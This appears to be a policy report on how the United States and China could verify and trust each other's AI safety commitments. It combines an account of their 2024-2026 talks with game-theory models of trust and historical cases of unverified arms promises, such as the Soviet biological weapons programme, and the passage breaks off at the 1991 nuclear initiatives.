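# Verification and trust in AI safety talks between rival states

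## What have the United States and China agreed in their talks on AI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete for first place. They have held official talks about its dangers since May 2024. In those talks, and at the summits around them, each government has made promises, for instance to keep people in charge of decisions about nuclear weapons and to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents. Neither can check whether the other keeps such promises, and nothing they have announced so far would let them. Is a rival's promise enough, and if not, what could the two governments add?

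In this report, an assurance is a state's statement about what it does or will do, offered without the means to check it. Trust is one state's estimate of how likely the other is to keep its word when it could gain by breaking it. This estimate can be wrong, and it can differ from one subject to another. Monitoring is the collection of evidence, such as satellite pictures, sensor readings or inspectors' notes. Verification includes both monitoring and judging from the evidence whether the other party is keeping its commitment. For example, photographing a new data centre is monitoring, and concluding that the building breaks an agreed limit completes the verification.

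Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Compute is the computing power used to train and run these models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. It comes up repeatedly in the diplomacy because the United States restricts the sale of the best chips to China, and China objects.

### Geneva and the gap after it

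The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a May 2026 article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, describes both delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, which included senior officials for AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator took part in a supporting role.

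Geopolitechs infers from this line-up that Washington treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated it more as a way of steadying the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks before. Delegation lists are weak evidence of a government's motives, but the complaints each side brought to Geneva fit this reading fairly well. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. The two sides also disagreed about who should write the world's rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the United States did not endorse that and avoided words as firm as "rules" and "standards".

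Each government then published its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rule.

Both sides signalled that they wanted to continue, and Geopolitechs at one point reported that they had agreed to hold a second round, but none followed. According to the newsletter, Washington lost interest after Donald Trump returned to office. It says his administration was lukewarm about an AI safety dialogue and the real bargaining was over chip exports and compute. This explains the lack of a second round from January 2025 onwards, but not in the eight months before, when the administration that had sent the Geneva delegation was still in power. Perhaps neither side had much reason to hurry back, because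 one wanted to discuss misuse and the other export controls, but that is conjecture.

The one promise from 2024 came in November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first human-control pledge, a promise that people, not AI, will make certain military decisions. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the pledge. Geopolitechs also discusses the pledge but doesn't link it to the dialogue. Although the announcement came from the White House, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also treats the pledge as an existing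 consensus between the two countries, and he proposes extending it to Britain, France and Russia.

Official talks stopped after Lima. AI Safety in China describes a "two year freeze" from Geneva to the spring of 2026. Some Chinese figures publicly called for the freeze to end. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments to revive their dialogue. A month later in Munich, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

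### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on a dialogue about it between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, State Council website, 2026). Guo gave no agenda, date or list of participants.

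The United States had published no matching text at that point. The White House put deals for American workers, farmers and industry in the headline of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and according to Geopolitechs it had not formally announced the AI dialogue when Guo spoke. Instead, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each discussed the talks in a television interview, and their accounts differed somewhat. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries would agree on guardrails, he said that they had talked about it and that it "could be". He added that guardrails were hard to propose to a competitor. Bessent was much more definite on CNBC, saying that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists or criminals.

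In May the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI without saying what it would cover. Bessent, the American minister, named a narrow subject, but China did not confirm it. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had hinted at something wider, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would check their brakes before setting off. Bessent also said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. AI Safety in China noted that Beijing had not confirmed this timetable either, and the date slipped. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials now planned to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

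### Two lists from Washington, September 2026

In September, the two countries discussed AI as one item in a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report of 21 September, describes the exchanges on AI as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The earlier meeting in Geneva had been devoted to AI and led by the National Security Council and the State Department. This time, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke about AI for the United States. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek.

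Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results rather than a joint statement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the Friday night, and Xinhua published the Chinese list, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026; "China and the US reach eight points of consensus"), a few hours later. AI is the seventh of the eight Chinese points.

The American list, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches the Chinese one in substance. Both provide for a dialogue in which the two countries exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and for a communication channel for incidents (the "incident channel" below). Neither includes the qualification about national security that Bessent had attached to the American proposal a few days earlier.

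The differences are in the name, the tense and the date.

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and stated that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list refers to an "artificial intelligence dialogue" (人工智能对话) and does not mention any agreement about terms. Xinhua's English bulletin, *Urgent* (2026), also uses "artificial intelligence", so translation does not explain the difference. HK01's *中美成果清單比較*, a Hong Kong comparison of the two lists, describes the mismatch as the most eye-catching point in the AI passages. The choice of term matters little for safety and neither government had anything to hide about it, yet one announced an agreement that the other left out of its own account.

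The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, whereas in the Chinese version they agreed to establish it. Yet both texts call the coming meeting the "next" one, probably because officials were counting the session in the trade talks as the first. The next exchange was to occur "by November 2026" according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one.

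Each list also has items that the other lacks. HK01 found that only the White House version mentions Chinese purchases of coal and American worries about rare earths. The Chinese version alone includes a promise by the two militaries to soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed to both governments the plan to speed up that work. Selective lists are normal after a summit, so an omission alone is weak evidence of disagreement. Still, such lists make it hard for an outsider to tell a shared commitment from one side's description of the conversation.

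The texts are short even where they match. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips and servers, and two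 Chinese ministries protested.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own version.

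American officials gave their version in spoken remarks instead. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", and reports that he said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff also prints Xinhua's sentence, which does not mention the military and reports what Xi told Trump the two countries should do, whereas Bessent described an agreement already reached. Both could be accurate accounts of one conversation, but only the American one amounts to a new pledge of human control over AI in the armed forces.

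Trump went further the same day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In September he had still been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report, called this a significant change and noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In China, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) presented the announcement a little more weakly, as Trump's remark that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards. It also quoted Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, who thought that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

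The guardrails are also hard to reconcile with what Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that same week. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* ("Trump at the APEC summit came out against global regulation of AI") reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology and anything else that might control or restrain it. A deal between two governments is not global regulation, so the first objection leaves room for one, but the second leaves very little.

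It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the "next exchange" that both governments had promised for November. The Korea Times had taken the American fact sheet to mean the leaders' meeting there, and Bessent's speech suggests the same. KJZZ's account of the trip, which runs to 21 November, mentions no separate session of officials on AI, but officials could have met quietly that week or later in the month. Trump and Xi had an opportunity to issue a joint text on AI but did not. On the day they met, they joined the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in a declaration on reducing nuclear risks, with the same wording for all three. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

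The commitments that either government had announced by 21 November 2026 are these:

| Commitment | Who announced it | The other side's account | Means of checking announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | White House | A Chinese scholar treats it as an existing consensus | None |
| Government dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | China in May, both in September | Matches, apart from the name and "established" | None, though each side can see whether the other attends |
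| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both | Matches, apart from "SI" and "AI" | None |
| Exchange of practices for testing models (November 2026) | Bessent, as an expectation | General coordination on safety risks | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | Bessent | AI "under human control", with no mention of the military | None |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump | State media report it as Trump's remark | None, and no content yet |

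## Why do rival states doubt each other's assurances?

The United States and China could both mean every promise they have made about AI and still have good reason to doubt each other. Neither government can see the other's plans, no court can force either to keep its promises, and a government that trusts wrongly could lose a great deal. Political scientists have studied this problem in the context of weapons since the Cold War, and their models specify fairly precisely how much trust a state needs before restraint is worth the risk.

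### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Inside a country, people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but states often have no such harmless option. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet of its own before the First World War, the British concluded that it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he thought the British often overlooked how their own navy threatened German trade and colonies.

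The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections would look like a sign of aggression even if they came from fear.

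The American chip controls have a similar effect. Even if Washington means them as protection, Beijing calls them an attempt to hold back Chinese development, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the think tank Center for American Progress wrote before the September talks. AI is also harder to measure than navies were. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that planes and missiles are fairly easy to count and AI is not, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same programs and disagree about who is ahead.

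Even a sincere assurance may not last. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because minds change and new opportunities arise. So a state has to judge both whether its rival means the promise today and whether whoever governs the rival in five years will still want to keep it.

### Why talk is cheap

Suppose there are two kinds of rival state. An honest state prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead while the other side holds back, and a cheat prefers to race ahead. Both promise restraint, the honest state because that is its plan and the cheat because it gains most when the other side believes it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. A listener therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of state made it.

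A pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, by itself, gives a rival state little reason to change its estimate of whether the other side will comply. A government that was secretly automating its launch decisions would make the same pledge as one that meant to keep it, since admitting the automation would cause alarm and bring no benefit. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to such a pledge. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground. None of this shows that a government making the pledge is lying.

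A leader's words can reveal his intentions if they have consequences that a cheat would want to avoid. Voters or colleagues may punish a leader who publicly commits to a peaceful policy and then abandons it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, describes another way this can happen. If companies under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation, a well-meaning leader can reveal his intentions simply by announcing them. An AI pledge could work this way if it led companies to redirect large investments, which a vague pledge gives them no reason to do.

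### How much trust does restraint need?

Andrew Kydd turned these ideas into a model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and then in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines a state's trust as the probability it assigns to the other state being honest in the sense above. He does not treat trust as a virtue or assume that more of it is always better. Kydd argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

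An example shows how the probability matters. Two states each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI programs or race. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for one of the states, which is itself honest.

| Its own choice | The rival's choice | Value without early warning | Value with early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Restrain | 3 | 3 |
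| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Restrain | Race | −2 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is honest, and assume for now that an honest rival restrains and a cheat races. Without early warning, restraint is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 2. Racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is better only if 6*p* − 2 is greater than 2*p* + 1, which requires *p* to be above 75%. A state that sees a 70% chance that its rival is honest still does better on average by racing.

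Two honest states can therefore end up in a race that neither wants. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is honest, both race and get a payoff of 1, although both could have had 4 by holding back. Each state's racing then seems to confirm the other's suspicions. The situation is slightly worse than this calculation suggests, because an honest rival may also race out of fear. Each state's choice should therefore depend on the probability that its rival will hold back, which can be lower than the probability that the rival is honest.

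Now suppose that the state can monitor its rival and finds out early if the rival starts to race. It can restart its own program before it has fallen far behind, so misplaced restraint does it less harm. In the last column of the table, this outcome rises from −2 to 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, racing is still worth 2*p* + 1, and the threshold falls to 50%. The state at 70% should now restrain, although it trusts its rival no more than before, because verification has substituted for the missing trust. If the warning came so early that misplaced restraint was no worse than a mutual race, that outcome would be worth 1, and any trust above zero would be enough.

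How sure a state must be of its rival before holding back depends on two quantities: what it loses by restraining instead of racing against a racer, and what it gains by restraining instead of racing alongside an honest partner. The required confidence is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. In the first version of the example, the loss is 3 and the gain is 1, which gives the 75%. Jervis had listed most of the same influences without the arithmetic. He wrote that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings larger gains, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, a breakdown does more harm and being exploited does less harm. He thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, and the calculation supports his view. If a state believes that losing the AI race would be a catastrophe worth −10 instead of −2, it needs to be about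 92% sure of its rival before it holds back.

Jervis also wrote that when both sides are willing to cooperate if the other does, inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of coming dangers. But it cannot guarantee that the rival won't turn hostile later, and inspectors may see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

### What a costly signal does

A state can also try to raise the other's trust directly by sending a costly signal, an action that a cheat would lose too much by copying. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the signal should raise that trust.

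Suppose one state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is honest. The rival then takes a visible step, such as shutting down a large training run. If honest states would do this 90% of the time and cheats 20% of the time, then out of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 honest ones and 10 of the 50 cheats would take the step. Since 45 of those 55 are honest, trust rises to about 82%, which is enough for restraint in the example above, even without early warning. If the rival does not take the step, trust falls to about 11%, because only 5 of the 45 rivals that don't take it are honest.

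If 50 of 100 states are honest and 50 are cheats, and 90% of each group makes the same statement, then 45 honest states and 45 cheats make it. The chance that a state making the statement is honest is still 50%. A more solemn or detailed statement raises trust only if cheats are less willing than honest states to make it.

Signals and verification can also work together. If a state starts with only 25% trust in its rival, seeing the same costly step would raise that trust to 60%. The state should then hold back if it has early warning and race if it doesn't.

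A concession has to be the right size to reassure a rival. A cheat will make a small one to win a bigger prize later, while an honest state may be too frightened to make a very large one. Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must plan for the worst, think that the right size seldom exists. Kydd answers them with a two-round game that has lower stakes in the first round. He proves that, however low trust is at the start, honest states will cooperate and cheats won't at some level of first-round stakes. The proof works because both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the cheat gives up something it wants by cooperating.

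There is always some level of first-round importance at which the signal works, but the range can be narrow. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of the game with simple payoffs. If initial trust is one in three, the signal works when the first round matters between about two-thirds as much and twice as much as the second. If trust is one in ten, working through the same payoffs gives a range of only 20% to 25% of the second round's importance. Two very suspicious governments would have to choose their first step very precisely, without knowing each other's payoffs.

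Yoder and Haynes also tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They had 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money in a laboratory at Purdue University. The computer assigned each player to be benign or hostile, which set their payoffs, and told players only the odds that their partner was benign. As the model predicts, players who cooperated were benign less than 60% of the time when the first round mattered little, but nearly 85% of the time when it mattered most, and cooperation between benign pairs peaked at intermediate stakes. However, initial trust mattered far more than the model predicts. When the odds of a benign partner were one in three, 60–80% of benign pairs still ended in conflict, even at the intermediate stakes that favour cooperation.

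The experiment was deliberately designed to make trust easy to build. The players knew the exact payoffs and odds, and they saw every move their partner made. Students playing for a dollar are a poor proxy for political leaders, but governments have none of these advantages, so it would be surprising if they built trust more smoothly.

Kydd's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s took a series of steps to pull the Soviet Union back from Europe, many without asking for anything in return. An expansionist leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers.

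China has in effect asked the United States to back its assurances on AI with actions that an insincere government would avoid. In a post in late August 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that Washington first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and suggested investigations and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already done most of this. Among other things, Washington restricted the release of some American models and kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks.

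These restrictions did cost American companies something, but they are weaker evidence of restraint than the think tank suggests. A government that planned to race would also want to keep its best hacking tools out of foreign hands, and limiting who can use a model does not slow the work on the next one. The administration's licensing system for frontier models is also secret, so China cannot see the sacrifices it involves or learn much from them.

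### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The worked example above is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters will eat well if everyone stays at his post to trap a stag, but any of them might leave to chase a rabbit. Nobody wants to leave if the others stay, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that they will. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Enough trust can move them from racing to holding back, which is better for both.

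If racing while the other side restrains is worth 5 instead of 3, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then has the higher payoff whether the other state races (1 rather than −2) or restrains (5 rather than 4). Each state should therefore race even if it is certain that the other will keep its assurance of restraint, and both end up with 1. To make restraint worthwhile, the states have to change the payoffs, for instance by making it likely enough that a cheat will get caught and lose its gains.

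So it matters a great deal which game the United States and China are in, and researchers disagree.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In the baseline, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances alone, 2.5 if both countries pause, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the extra value of strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan says that the values are illustrative and that no evidence guides the ones for survival and control.

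The ordering depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of disaster from one country advancing alone were above 34% instead of 20%, Gan's formula would value advancing alone less than a mutual pause, and the model would describe an assurance game. Much of the disagreement over which game applies depends on how dangerous each government thinks advancing alone would be.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls or upset a country's own political order. If the chance of any of these is more than negligible, both governments should prefer that neither builds superintelligence. The remaining problem is whether each can trust the other not to build it.

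Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat both views as special cases in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, the outcome depends on the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the harm that losing control of it would cause. When leaders think that harm would be low and the countries are nearly level, both race. When leaders think it would be extremely high, both pause even without trust. In some cases between these extremes, both would pause if they could rely on each other. It is also possible that the leading country is worried enough to pause while the one behind sees its chance and races. The situation could therefore be an assurance game for Washington but not for Beijing, or the other way round.

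The leaders' perception of the danger is what counts, but it is hard to observe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, but much of their evidence comes from experts' open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the fears of people who won't make the decision. The leaders' own remarks are mixed. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he sees a prize worth cheating for. Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is the reasoning of a player in an assurance game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to pause even if China did. But it may just have been a convenient way to end the conversation.

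The evidence about China is also mixed. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has pointed to a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's ambition, not government policy, but the Chinese government has not stopped it.

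*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. The most obvious gap is that each game has a single moment of choice, whereas governments can slow down a little, watch what happens and respond.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every year the two states play the version in which cheating earns 5, and that each will race forever once the other has cheated. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in the first year, then 1 instead of 4 in every later year. It benefits only if it values next year less than a quarter as much as this year. Jervis wrote that a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt. He also recommended breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether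 the other has kept its part and loses little if it hasn't.

Repetition deters cheating only if the injured state can detect it and retaliate afterwards, and with AI either condition might fail. If the first country to reach some level of AI gained a permanent advantage, the last round would come without warning, and there would be no later round in which to punish cheating. Gan assumes this in the game, which allows no punishment after a late breakout.

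The assumption that a secret breakout would be decisive is a strong one, as Gan's own simulation shows. In it, a follower that secretly advances during a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in the fortieth month. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting damage before then. Otherwise, the leader can still punish the cheating, and the case for repeated dealings largely holds.

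## Have rival states kept promises that nobody could check?

If the models of trust are right, a promise that nobody can check should hold when both sides prefer restraint, and fail when one of them gains by cheating. Three promises between rivals, all made without inspections, offer a test. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. In 1991, the two countries announced matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and both seem largely to have carried them out. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and the record on that promise is mixed.

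### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already announced the end of its offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The treaty had no measures for verification or compliance, as Rosenberg points out in *Allergic Reaction*. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

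The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928, using germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to start a second, larger programme to between 1969 and 1971. This programme, which began in about 1972, would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Moscow therefore decided to expand its work at about the time it agreed to the ban on biological weapons. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biologists had fallen behind in their field and used the promise of new weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country. The official documents are still secret, and the scientists who have talked about the programme were not senior enough to know exactly why the leaders approved it.

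Fear may also have played a part. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological programme. The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. If Soviet leaders believed this, they thought they were keeping up with a rival that was cheating. The United States had stopped, as it said, but the treaty gave it no way to prove this.

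Outsiders could see very little of the Soviet bioweapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company. The West learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

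### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An accident exposed at least part of the programme. In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, now Yekaterinburg. Wampler and Blanton (2001) tell the story from declassified American documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. As more reports came out, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages they had collected in the spring, when nobody had known what to look for. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

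The United States made its suspicions public in early 1980. Moscow replied that people had eaten meat from infected cattle. The lie was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Moscow also kept foreign investigators out of the city.

The Central Intelligence Agency asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at its evidence. He wasn't convinced. Most of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. When Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States in 1988, Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible", and the next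 year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological weapons site. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military research was to blame. The Los Angeles Times reported that admission in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992).

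Russia then let Meselson's team into the city. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with wind records. Its report, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Scientists could have done most of this work in 1979 if Moscow had let them in.

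Part of the dispute continued after the visits. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that defensive research might explain. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had defected, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

The American accusation did not stop the programme. By Yeltsin's account, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had ordered the laboratories closed after the accident, but the military moved them instead. Wampler and Blanton describe a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, but by 1998 a Russian general was again denying that the military had caused the outbreak, and Zilinskas reports that senior officials under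 Vladimir Putin have claimed that the whole Soviet programme was defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still finds considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

### The verification protocol that failed

Members of the treaty spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare some of their biological sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. The government release *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001) reprints the statement by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley.

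Mahley argued mainly that there were too many biological sites to inspect. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Inspectors can visit these plants regularly, and an undeclared one raises suspicion. But almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands. Under the protocol, members would have declared only some of their sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. He concluded that this would not deter cheating but would put companies' secrets and American research on defences at risk.

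James Leonard, a former American arms control ambassador, disagreed. He had told a House hearing two weeks earlier that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its "clear imperfections", according to the government's introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Even a flawed system of visits might have given investigators a way into a city like Sverdlovsk.

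That September, the United States had to defend secret biodefence projects of its own that had just become public. The administration said they fully complied with the treaty, and a Pentagon spokeswoman denied that the wish to keep them confidential had played any part in rejecting the protocol. A former general counsel of the American arms control agency disputed the administration's reading of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. The dispute doesn't show that the United States broke the ban. But without inspections, foreign governments had only Washington's word that the work was defensive, much as Washington had once had only Moscow's word about the meat.

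### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would cut its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. It would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two governments signed nothing, exchanged no data and arranged no inspections, and either could withdraw its promise without telling the other.

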